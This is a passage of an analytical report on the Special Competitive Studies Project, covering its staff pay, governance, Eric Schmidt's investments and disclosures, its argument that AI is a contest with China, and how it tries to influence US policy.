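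Executive pay gives a minimum for some years. The table shows what the Fund paid SCSP's best-paid staff in dollars, excluding benefits.

| Name | 2021 (part year) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yll Bajraktari, chief executive | 176,125 | 579,500 | 341,718 | 0 |
| Michael Gable, chief operating officer | 160,966 | 407,000 | 463,500 | 418,971 |
| Angela Ponmakha, chief of staff | 82,197 | 362,700 | 411,500 | 371,658 |
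| Tara Rigler, communications | 66,250 | 304,750 | 342,525 | not listed |
| PJ Maykish, strategy | not listed | 301,958 | 345,080 | not listed |
| Joe Wang, global affairs | not listed | not listed | 298,650 | not listed |

The five people listed for 2022 earned almost $2 million in total, close to SCSP's total spending in 2021. Foundations have to list only their officers and their five best-paid other employees, so someone missing from the list may still have worked there.

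The 2023 return describes Bajraktari as chief executive until May of that year, and the 2024 return lists him as chief executive again but with no pay, although he ran SCSP throughout. Another body may have started paying him in mid-2023, which would fit the 2026 directory entry about a different parent, but no public filing confirms this.

### How many people work there

Published counts of SCSP's staff range from about 30 to 52, mainly because they include different people. In December 2025 its team page listed the chief executive, 23 other staff and 29 "current and former" research assistants. Adding the 23 and the 29 gives 52, but this includes people who had left and double-counts Luke Vannurden, who is listed as both a research assistant and a director. The lower count, of 30 full-time staff, dates from 2023 and may have been right then. At the end of 2025 SCSP had about 24 core staff,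 plus however many research assistants were working there at the time.

Counts of former commission staff differ for the same reason. In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project found at least 13 at SCSP besides Bajraktari, apparently including people whom SCSP lists as research assistants or outside advisers. On the December 2025 page, 14 of the 23 other staff mention the commission in their biographies. With Bajraktari, commission veterans made up 15 of 24 staff, still a majority four years after the commission closed.

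### Who controls it

At the launch, SCSP announced a bipartisan board of national security leaders. Besides Schmidt and Work, its members were Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama; Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. According to AI Today, Thornberry had made the call that brought Schmidt to the commission in 2018.

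All four of Schmidt's colleagues were still there in December 2025, but SCSP calls them its "Board of Advisors". Advisers can influence an organisation and lend it credibility, but they do not normally control its money or appoint its chief executive. If SCSP is part of the Fund, the Fund's directors hold those powers. ProPublica lists only two for 2024, Eric and Wendy Schmidt. A third, Eric Braverman, had left in August 2023. The Schmidts take no pay. In 2021 the Fund reported that each gave it about an hour a week, so Bajraktari probably makes most day-to-day decisions. But no independent director could outvote the donors on SCSP's direction.

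SCSP also names more than 40 current and former expert advisers. Four of them, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz and Mignon Clyburn, served on the commission. Others include the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Many of the advisers come from the defence or technology industries, but the list also includes academics such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

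### What companies contribute

Companies support SCSP's work most visibly by taking part in the AI+ Expo. Goldman reported that Lockheed Martin gave demonstrations there in 2025 and OpenAI promoted its work with a government laboratory. Tesla showed its self-driving technology while its chief executive, Elon Musk, was pressing lawmakers on rules for autonomous vehicles. Goldman wrote that there was "soft lobbying" throughout the event. Some participants took a different view of the technology, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, which used its stand to ask whether AI makes wars better or worse.

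Neither Goldman's report nor ProPublica's figures show how much companies pay for sponsorship or stands. The Fund reported only $0.8 million of "other income" in 2024, but it may have recorded sponsorship under another heading, or another body may have received it. Because SCSP has Schmidt's money, it depends less on companies than a think tank that must raise its whole budget each year. But it still needs well-known exhibitors to attract officials and the public, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

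### Schmidt's investments while he led the commission

The main ethical complaint about Schmidt is that he advised the government to spend more on AI while he owned shares in companies that could benefit. In October 2022, CNBC reported that he had helped write federal AI laws without publicly disclosing investments in AI start-ups.

Schmidt had given the government a 38-page ethics disclosure, but it was not public, and the government later refused to release it to EPIC. Winters noted that it was far longer than his fellow commissioners' disclosures, which is unsurprising given how many investments he had. Federal ethics rules keep many part-time advisers' disclosures confidential, so the secrecy may have been the government's decision rather than Schmidt's. Still, the public could not compare his holdings with the commission's advice.

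Winters compiled a partial list from other sources. It included the AI company Abacus.AI and Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military and had won several government contracts. Schmidt also held a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and had helped found Civis Analytics, a data company. The list also included SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, but it became independent of Google's parent company only after the commission had closed. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a trade-press summary of another report, says that his funds, or funds in which he had a stake, backed at least 57 AI companies.

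An investor in dozens of AI companies almost certainly has a conflict of interest, but a specific one is hard to identify because he would probably gain from almost any increase in AI spending, including increases that serve the public well. Evidence that a recommendation favoured one of his companies over its competitors would be more serious. Neither Winters nor the Tech Transparency Project, in its account of Schmidt's network, identified such a recommendation.

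Some of his interests may even have conflicted with the commission's advice. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, and presents it as part of his links with China's AI industry. If the investment depended on Chinese technology companies, tougher American policy towards them could have reduced its value. The group accused him of hypocrisy, but the investment is poor evidence that he exaggerated the Chinese threat to make money.

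The Tech Transparency Project argued in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his associates played a major role in shaping the 2022 law that subsidised American chip manufacturing, and that his investments could benefit from it. The commission had publicly recommended federal support for chipmaking, so this role was not secret. His investments would actually benefit only if a company he owned received money under the law.

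### What he had to disclose as a witness

After leaving the commission, Schmidt no longer had to file ethics disclosures as a member. As SCSP's chair, he must make public disclosures mainly when he testifies to Congress. House rules require private witnesses to submit a CV and disclose certain federal grants and contracts from the previous three years, as well as certain payments from foreign governments. Witnesses must also say whether they are directors, officers or advisers of organisations with an interest in the subject. The committee should publish these disclosures a day before the hearing if it can, and no later than a day afterwards.

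Schmidt (2023) filed the form *Witness Disclosure Requirement* with the House committee on competition with China. He reported no related federal contracts or foreign government payments for himself or SCSP. He said he had "numerous investments" and named Hillspire, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and Rebellion Defense among the companies for which he was a director, officer or adviser.

The rules require little disclosure on the form. Schmidt did not have to list his shareholdings or their value. The question about federal contracts covered only the witness and the organisation he represented, so Schmidt could correctly answer "None" even though Rebellion Defense had sold software to the government. Members of Congress could learn from the form that he had ties to a defence company, but not how much he stood to gain from higher defence spending.

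### Payments to other Schmidt organisations

The limits on self-dealing have an exception for professional services. A foundation may pay its donors, its managers or companies they control a reasonable price for services that its charitable work requires.

In 2021, the two highest-paid contractors of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation were both connected to the Schmidts. The Fund reported paying $11.0 million to Futures Action Network, the company behind Schmidt Futures, for advice on grants, and $2.4 million to Hillspire, the family's investment office, for legal, accounting, computing and investment services. Together these payments made up about 17% of the Fund's spending that year. The Fund stated on its tax return that all its dealings with insiders fell within the legal exceptions, but the return does not give enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the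 prices were reasonable.

In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid at least two employees of the White House science office. The payments relied on a federal programme that lets nonprofits and universities, but not for-profit companies, lend experts to the government. Schmidt Futures could still give money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed the fellows. Rachel Wallace, the science office's former general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest.

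Schmidt Futures replied that it was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that contributed to the federation's programme. The Tech Transparency Project thought this understated Schmidt Futures' role, because the federation listed it first among its funders and a journal article said Schmidt Futures had led the effort to set up the programme. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows in federal agencies, two of whom called themselves Schmidt fellows, and argued that many of their posts matched Schmidt's financial interests. That is weak evidence of intent, because anyone who invests in AI, energy and biotechnology has interests that overlap with the work of most large agencies. The salaries are a stronger reason for concern, because staff who advise the president may hesitate to oppose a donor who helps pay them.

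### Defence ventures since the commission

Schmidt's support for defence technology continued after the commission closed. The Tech Transparency Project reported that he was building America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that sought public money to back defence-related start-ups. Gilman Louie, a former member of the commission, led it, and Flournoy was a director. The Schmidts' Fund gave $3 million for the project in 2021, through another nonprofit. The watchdog warned that Schmidt could use his influence there to steer public money to companies he had invested in, but it reported no case of this.

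Schmidt also leads an American drone company, Swift Beat. At the June 2025 Expo he described an army built around networked drones and said many of the companies that wanted to build them were exhibiting there. Goldman reported him saying, "I want a small amount of the government's money to go into that industry." The following month Ukraine announced an agreement to produce drones with Swift Beat. He was using an event run by his tax-exempt think tank to argue for public spending on an industry in which he had a direct commercial interest. Such advocacy is usually legal, and he may believe that the United States needs more drones.

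None of these complaints has led to a known finding that Schmidt broke an ethics rule. Records from his time as chair would help settle the remaining doubts. His withheld disclosure would show what he owned, and any recusal records would show whether he stepped aside when the commission discussed matters affecting his holdings.

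## The argument that AI is a contest with China

SCSP sees AI as the centre of a long rivalry between the United States and China, and most of its recommendations depend on that view. In the preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari called competition with China "the defining feature of world politics today" and wrote that it focused on leadership and market share in a group of new technologies.

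In the same report, SCSP described what losing would look like. Chinese companies would replace American ones in cloud computing, social media and internet search. Countries that relied on Chinese networks would be unwilling to oppose Beijing in a crisis. China would annex Taiwan and could cut off the American supply of advanced chips and rare earth minerals. SCSP called a losing scenario plausible, without estimating how likely it was, and expected the outcome of the contest to be clear by 2030.

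SCSP has made its case in many reports and statements since 2022. Together they amount to an argument with five steps:

1. AI decides which countries have economic and military power.
2. China's government has organised itself to lead in AI.
3. The country that leads will set the rules for the rest of the world.
4. A country that loses the lead will find it hard to regain.
5. The US government must therefore organise to win.

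The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a lost lead were easy to regain, for example, the United States could safely fall behind for a few years.

### 1. AI decides economic and military power

SCSP's main concept is innovation power, which Bajraktari defined for the Senate as "the ability to invent, adopt, and integrate new technologies". He argued that this ability lets a country strengthen its defences and its economy at the same time. SCSP's *Generative AI* (2023) applies the idea to generative AI, claiming that the technology changes how innovation itself works, so the first nation to master it would gain military, economic and cultural strength together.

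The military evidence is strongest in cyber operations. Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that the best human experts had missed, and JPMorganChase warned in a report on the competition that such an advance could widen the gap between countries overnight. There is less economic evidence, and SCSP relied mainly on history, arguing that the countries able to harness earlier waves of technology did best.

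But a country can invent a technology and still gain less from it than a rival that uses it more widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this could happen with AI. Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers can use cheap open models and generate real-world data as they do. American companies might then be unable to match the results even if their models scored higher on tests. Similarly, according to SCSP's *Key Findings*, the United States leads in innovation, while China is better at turning inventions into products in areas such as synthetic biology.

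SCSP can reply that its definition of innovation power has always included adoption. Its newer method, the Tech Scorecard introduced in SCSP's *Project Overview*, rates countries on industrial capacity, markets, talent and national leverage as well as innovation. This is a good answer, but it means that having the best model is only one source of power among several. A short lead at the frontier is then worth less than SCSP implied in 2023, when it wrote about the first nation to master the technology.

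### 2. China's government has organised itself to lead

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. SCSP wrote that "China organized for victory" while the United States had no comparable plan until NSCAI produced one four years later. SCSP also cited nearly $250 billion of Chinese spending on industrial policy in 2019 and a $2.7 trillion campaign to build digital infrastructure, though both figures cover much more than AI.

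Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) gave more specific evidence about the data centres China uses to train and run AI. Strider, a commercial intelligence company, supplied the data, and SCSP supplied expertise on policy and national security. Strider looked for Chinese-owned facilities that public sources called "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers". It kept those that their owners had announced before March 2025 and that authoritative Chinese sources linked to machine learning or similar work. It found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 were planned or under construction.

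The best-known result is that these centres had more than 750 exaflops of computing capacity (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). China's official target for AI computing in 2025 was 105 exaflops, so the country seemed to be far ahead of its plan.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Strider and SCSP said their total included capacity that might take another five to ten years to build. Operating centres accounted for about 350 exaflops, which is probably too high, because the study classed partly built centres as operating and counted their full planned capacity. The study also mixed figures for two levels of numerical precision, and Strider often could not tell which one a source had used. Chips can do roughly twice as many calculations per second at the lower precision, which suits AI, so the official target might be equivalent to 210 exaflops at that precision.

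China may well have met its target, but the study cannot show by how much. It also gives inconsistent counts of the centres that make up the total, ranging from 168 to 184. Because Strider counted only Chinese-owned centres, its figures do not show whether China was gaining on the United States.

The study's other main finding was that 88 of the 856 organisations Strider examined, about 10%, had ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under US restrictions. The 856 included the centres' owners, operators, technology suppliers and parent companies. A tie could be as slight as registering as a military supplier, so the figure does little to support the study's claim that the armed forces were "a central beneficiary" of the construction. A centre in Chengdu is better evidence, since it advertised help with military drones and with analysing images for combat. That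 centre relied on 49 foreign software applications and only 11 Chinese ones, so it was far from self-sufficient.

Strider and SCSP concluded that the construction was state-driven and "not a market trend". In contrast, Lin (2026) argued in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than 30 provincial governments finance their own favourites. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing, without mentioning national security. SCSP's 2023 staff list includes a David Lin, so this argument may come from one of its own analysts.

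The Strider study hints at the same problem. It noted that Beijing ordered "rigid implementation" of its data centre plan in 2023, which suggests that builders had not been following it closely.

A defender of SCSP could answer that central direction and fierce competition can work together, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* suggests. Beijing can also legally compel its companies to help the state, as Lin acknowledged. A rival whose companies have survived a price war may be as formidable as one with a good central plan. But if competition explains much of China's progress, that progress is poor evidence that governments win technology contests by organising them.

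### 3. The leader sets the world's rules

SCSP made American rule-setting one of its two measures of success in 2023. Bajraktari put the idea more strongly when he presented the Strider study in May 2025. He called the competition a zero-sum game and said, "Whoever ends up being the first will set the rules of the road", according to AFCEA's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge*.

SCSP's main precedent is fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. By its account, Chinese companies were on course to control the equipment in much of the world's internet, and the United States had no competing product ready. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) used the same history to warn about Chinese AI. A congressional committee had called equipment from Huawei and ZTE a threat in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions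 of dollars.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a country must be first in AI to gain influence or set the rules. Huawei gained influence by selling good equipment cheaply to many customers, not by having the most advanced laboratory. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, found that African developers choose models according to cost, access and how much control they keep, so the most capable American model may not be the obvious choice for them. Countries can also make rules without leading in the technology. SCSP warned in 2022 that foreign regulations, including the European Union's, might bind American companies.

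SCSP has since moved towards its critics on this point, notably in its October 2026 report on the AI diffusion race. According to NewsUSA's *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, a sponsored article about an SCSP memo, technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI by default. This version of the argument is easier to defend, because widely used systems tend to set technical standards and habits. But it also implies that China could set those standards without leading in technology, if its systems were widely used.

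### 4. A lost lead is hard to regain

SCSP calls the years to 2030 the critical window for shaping the future. In 2022 it argued that companies and countries would soon establish the dominant technology platforms, and that China's leaders might take more risks before an ageing population and a slowing economy constrained them.

Chipmaking is its best example. American companies moved production abroad because it made business sense, and the US share of world chip manufacturing fell to a historic low. Congress then committed billions of dollars to rebuilding the industry. SCSP still expected the recovery to need more policy changes and a larger skilled workforce.

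AI models have been different so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek almost caught up with the leading American models in January 2025, but American developers then pulled further ahead within the year. Software companies can often switch AI models in much less time than the years it takes to build a factory. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticised Washington's belief that it could lock in an advantage over China.

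The strongest reply is that AI may soon improve itself, so a small lead would grow instead of shrinking. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, might arrive as early as 2025 to 2027, citing an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If such systems speed up research enough, the history of earlier models will be a poor guide. Otherwise, the case for a permanent loss depends mostly on customers getting used to one country's products, and the Huawei episode shows that even this can be reversed, though at a high price.

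SCSP's account of China's weaknesses also complicates the premise. If China's economic prospects worsen after 2030, the United States' relative position may improve over time, and a temporary Chinese lead would be less likely to last. SCSP anticipated this objection by adding that technology might let China escape its decline.

### 5. The US government must organise to win

SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda* lists six challenges that the United States "must win", starting with a national process for identifying promising technologies. Bajraktari told the Senate that success would require action on funding, research tools, people, government organisation and regulation. The reasoning is that companies pursue profits, which may leave the country without things it needs, as happened with chip factories and 5G equipment.

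But the United States built its lead in AI without much central organisation. SCSP reported that American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023. In their 2022 preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari noted a long history of "misguided anxiety" about whether a free society could compete with central planning. They took that history as a reason for confidence, but it could equally be a reason to doubt alarming forecasts like theirs.

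SCSP's case is stronger for open-weight models than for the overall lead. Anyone can download and run these models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. American companies that sell access to their best models have little reason to give them away, so the market may not close this gap on its own.

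Even then, organising through the US government alone may be too narrow. Rhodium Group argued that no single Western market is large enough to match the pull of China's, and that the United States and its allies would need to pool their demand and production. SCSP also wants to work with allies, but it usually starts with what Washington should do, whereas Rhodium treats the alliance as the source of the necessary scale.

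### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

SCSP's forecast that China would catch up has been fairly accurate, although China's progress was uneven. In 2022 SCSP said that the United States had "a small lead" in AI and that China was closing in quickly. A year later it said that China's generative AI lagged, and in January 2025 it called both the lead and its direction "contested".

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, allows a rough check. The figures below come from SCSP's October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP estimated the first three from a chart.

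| Date or comparison | Approximate US lead in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Later: Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

The 26-point gap in 2023 suggests that the lead was larger than SCSP first described, or that it grew as generative AI took off. The later convergence supports SCSP's warning. Schmidt's estimate in May 2026 that China was within six months of the leading American models also fits the recent figures. In August, the UK's AI safety institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Comparing open models with closed ones is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States.

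**Open-weight models.** SCSP's 2022 description of defeat centred on platforms and networks that China would control, and did not include powerful Chinese models that anyone could download. By January 2025 SCSP had recognised the importance of such models, noting that Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chinese open-weight models have since become "unavoidable" worldwide, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to them.

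This is partly the spread of Chinese technology that SCSP feared, but users depend less on the supplier than they would with a telephone network. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. Users still take some risk because, as the House Committee on Homeland Security pointed out, a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. They may also lose access to newer versions. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely available. The House committee similarly believes that China has begun charging for what it first gave away.

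The evidence on chip export controls is mixed. In 2025 Strider and SCSP inferred from Chinese policy documents that American restrictions were having a real effect on China's computing capacity. Yet by May 2026 Schmidt doubted that the controls were still working. Both could be right if a chip shortage limits how much AI China can run, and so how many users it can serve, without stopping its best laboratories from building strong models.

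Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly used false accounts to distil American models without permission. SCSP reported that Anthropic had attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of these exchanges to Alibaba and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

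SCSP acknowledged that these were one company's allegations and that nobody had independently verified the counts. Anthropic, in which Schmidt has invested, has a commercial interest in stopping cheap copies of its models. The allegations may still be accurate, since Anthropic has traffic data that outsiders cannot see.

The House Committee on Homeland Security found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. SCSP was more careful, writing that test results cannot separate the gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation. The dates support its caution. The largest reported distillation campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, took place between April and June 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek had nearly closed the gap. That campaign therefore could not have contributed to DeepSeek's success, although earlier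 distillation of models from Anthropic or another company could have.

The accusation is also somewhat at odds with the fear that China will take the lead, because a company that learns mainly by copying can stay close behind the leader but needs other methods to get ahead. If the House committee is right, the more immediate problem is that American developers cannot keep their advantage to themselves for long.

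### Whether there is one race

Some critics reject the idea of a single race. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argued in a Foreign Affairs essay, reposted by QOSHE as *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), that the US government wrongly treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He thinks the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly treats national security as only one part of a broader rivalry.

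The objection matters because how long the competition lasts affects how much a government should sacrifice to win it. A government might reasonably neglect other goals for three years if victory would then be permanent. If the competition continues for decades, the government has more reason to protect its alliances, its finances and its ability to recover from mistakes.

SCSP's own work increasingly supports the critics here. It now tracks many technologies separately, and it designed the Tech Scorecard to go beyond "narrow binary comparisons". But it still describes 2030 as the critical window and says America must win by then. It has not explained what measurable result in 2030 would count as winning.

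Other analysts think China is mainly pursuing something other than superintelligence. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Much of the supporting evidence comes from the Strider study. When the study appeared in 2025, China's central government had no overall policy on artificial general intelligence. Local governments were subsidising companies that adopted AI and asking developers to solve practical problems in health and manufacturing. Chinese officials were also promoting "embodied intelligence", AI that works in the physical world through robots and vehicles.

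Beijing's emphasis on adoption may reflect necessity as much as choice. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to prefer useful applications to enormous training runs, and might change course if it had more chips. The state-linked Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence already aims to create general intelligent agents, and its experts have made their case at China's most important annual political meetings. Chinese companies have also stayed close to the frontier, whatever the government's priorities. So this emphasis on adoption does not show that China would decline to build superintelligence if it could.

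Another criticism is that talk of a race helps create one. If American officials say that only one country can win, Chinese officials have reason to see American chip restrictions as an attempt to hold back their country. They may then spend more on AI, which Americans can cite as proof that the race is real. SCSP nearly conceded part of this in 2022, when it wrote that without China as a competitor, many new technologies might look like areas for collaboration or ordinary commerce.

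Suspicion between the United States and China can affect even proposals for restraint. In September 2026, Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower frontier development, and each government treated the idea as benefiting the other side. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, published in SCSP's newsletter, that China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", while President Trump said that efforts to constrain AI would only benefit China.

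However, SCSP cannot have created this rivalry, because China announced its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before Congress set up NSCAI. Competitive language also does not always prevent cooperation. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for discussing incidents, although neither agreed to slow down. SCSP itself called in 2023 for dialogue and shared rules to avoid a destabilising arms race. Race language probably makes such agreements harder to reach, but it is only one cause of the mistrust between the two countries, alongside Taiwan, trade and their military plans.

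### Why other analysts find the threat real

Other organizations share SCSP's concern. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a detailed account that divides the risks of Chinese AI into three areas (CNAS 2026). First, it can strengthen China's armed forces and cyberattacks, and it may help develop biological weapons. Second, it can improve censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns. Third, it can give Chinese industry an advantage that leaves other countries dependent on it.

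In *Red Lines* (2026), the full CNAS report, Remler drew on his experience of AI policy at the State Department. His argument is mainly about the Chinese political system. The Communist Party does not tolerate independent centres of power, so a private Chinese company may be unable to refuse when the state wants to use its technology. This partly answers Lin's point about markets, because companies that build AI for profit and compete ferociously may still have to hand it over to the security services.

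The evidence of state use is stronger for some Chinese companies than for others. According to SCSP, documents show that Chinese state bodies have used or studied DeepSeek and Qwen models, while MiniMax and Moonshot have only indirect ties to the state. Strider and SCSP also described Tianji, a military AI platform from a company in Xiamen. The company advertises more than 70 uses, including missile defence and strikes on fast-moving targets, and its customers include 14 senior military organisations. The advertising may exaggerate what Tianji can do, but the customer list suggests that the armed forces are interested. Tianji was also built partly on an American language model, so the openness of American technology may have helped a Chinese military supplier.

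Those who share SCSP's concern disagree about whether a larger American lead would solve the problem. Anthropic thinks it would help. The company described two possible outcomes for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI, and one in which China is competitive near the frontier. It argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure the democratic lead, and that a large lead would also strengthen efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic would profit from both measures, since they would weaken its cheaper competitors.

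Many of the dangers CNAS describes would remain even with such a lead. A Chinese model that is a year behind can still help police monitor dissidents or help hackers find weaknesses in a power grid. Governments can reduce some of these dangers by securing their networks and checking the software they buy, whichever country has the best model.

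## How SCSP tries to change policy

SCSP wants the US government to reorganise itself for a long technology contest, but as a private foundation it is not allowed to urge lawmakers to pass a particular bill. It works mainly by giving officials ideas, evidence and chances to meet. It publishes reports, testifies, runs war games, pays for outside research and holds a large annual exhibition. The effect of these activities on policy is hard to find because officials hear similar advice from many other groups.

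### Reports and memos

SCSP said its first major report, published in 2022, was meant to raise issues for Congress and the administration so that the country would be in a better position by 2025. Its staff then wrote six panel reports that went into more detail. The one on technology platforms, *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, lists six staff members and seven outside advisers, including Condoleezza Rice, Reid Hoffman and Ben Horowitz. The staff wrote the text. SCSP cautioned that it was not a consensus document of everyone who had helped, so the well-known advisers add to the report's authority without being committed to its recommendations.

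In early 2025 SCSP began writing five-page "Memos to the President" for the new Trump administration. It also published a wider roadmap. In the *Cover Letter from the CEO*, Bajraktari told the administration that it had a rare chance to change the course of the century. Some of the memos' proposals had deadlines, so they are easier to check than the broad aims of 2022.

SCSP also takes its reports to journalists, whose coverage can bring a proposal to officials who would never read the full document. In September 2025 its vice president for policy, Ylber Bajraktari, and its defence director, James Ryseff, answered questions on the record from the Defense Writers Group (2025). The moderator thanked SCSP's communications chief for helping to organise such discussions of its reports.

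### Testimony

Congress and its advisory bodies sometimes invite SCSP to testify, which the lobbying rules allow. In February 2025, SCSP senior director David Lin testified to one of these advisory bodies at a hearing on whether China was achieving the goals of its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan (*Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2025).

SCSP's events and its statements to Congress can reach the same senators. In October 2023, Bajraktari gave a statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that year at which senators heard from outside experts. He addressed it to Senators Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich, who had all spoken at SCSP's technology summit the month before. Besides the $32 billion for AI research, he asked them for more H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers and a national commission on automation and the future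 of work.

This is good evidence that SCSP can get senators' attention, but in fiscal 2025 federal spending was still far below the $32 billion.

### War games, grants and universities

In a war game, teams play the opposing sides of an imagined conflict to see how their plans might work. In 2023, SCSP and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, ran a series of war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They wanted to find out how commercial technology could help Taiwan defend itself. That August, Ylber Bajraktari and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in Breaking Defense that certain technologies could defeat a Chinese missile barrage. The article brought the idea to a military audience, but it cannot show whether planners in Washington or Taipei changed anything. The results of any war game also depend heavily on its designers' assumptions, such as how many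 missiles each side has.

SCSP gives grants too. One supported the Critical Technology Tracker, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, uses to compare countries' research in important technologies. SCSP also supports a series of papers at Johns Hopkins University's Kissinger Center. Such grants produce evidence that policymakers can cite under another organisation's name. The institute's findings may be sound, but readers who notice that they match SCSP's views should know that SCSP helped pay for the tracker.

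SCSP's university workshops, which it calls NatSecTech, reach people who may enter government later, so any effect on policy would take years to appear. The 2023 workshops covered how competition with China affects society, the economy and defence. One took place at Dakota State University, whose president, José-Marie Griffiths, had served on NSCAI and now advises SCSP.

### The AI+ Expo and the Exchange

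SCSP's early events were for senior officials. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spoke at its 2022 summit. In May 2023 it hosted the Ash Carter Exchange, a defence and technology conference that honours a former defence secretary. The Expo, which began in 2024, was also for companies and the general public. The first Expo had more than 150 exhibitors and 200 sessions, according to The Washington Times (2024).

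The second Expo ran from 2 to 4 June 2025 at Washington's main convention centre, alongside the Exchange (Events DC, *SCSP AI+ Expo*). Entry was free and thousands of people came. Goldman described queues around the block. WTOP's *Robots roam the floor among racing drones at this AI expo* (2025) reported that companies, colleges, the military and other government agencies had stands, and that state governments came to persuade technology firms to relocate. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, told Goldman that he wanted to meet the people who decide where to invest. Rice spoke at the event. Protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during Schmidt's keynote.

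The 2026 Expo ran from 7 to 9 May. George Washington University, which also exhibited, named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services and the defence and energy departments among the exhibitors. Speakers in SCSP's *Insights at the AI+ Expo* included the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the acting labour secretary, a former Speaker of the House, and executives from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind. In *The Countdown is On*, Bajraktari (2026) also promised four members of Congress, sessions on Taiwan, India, Africa and Ukraine, and races between service members and AI-piloted drones. The last day was for families and students.

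Estimates of attendance differ. Two weeks before the event, Bajraktari told potential exhibitors to expect over 20,000 people, and ADST, a diplomatic history association that exhibited there, later gave the same figure. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a sales page for the next Expo, advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors. Not everyone who registers for a free event comes, so actual attendance may have been lower.

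The same page lists prices for 2027 stands, from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for the largest space. If 200 exhibitors each took the smallest standard stand, at $5,500, they would pay $1.1 million in total, plus the cost of any sponsorship.

The Expo's direct results are mostly meetings and publicity. Companies can show their products to the officials who regulate or buy them, and SCSP gets regular contact with both the companies and the officials. But a regulator may speak at the Expo without having accepted SCSP's advice.

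### One proposal from start to finish

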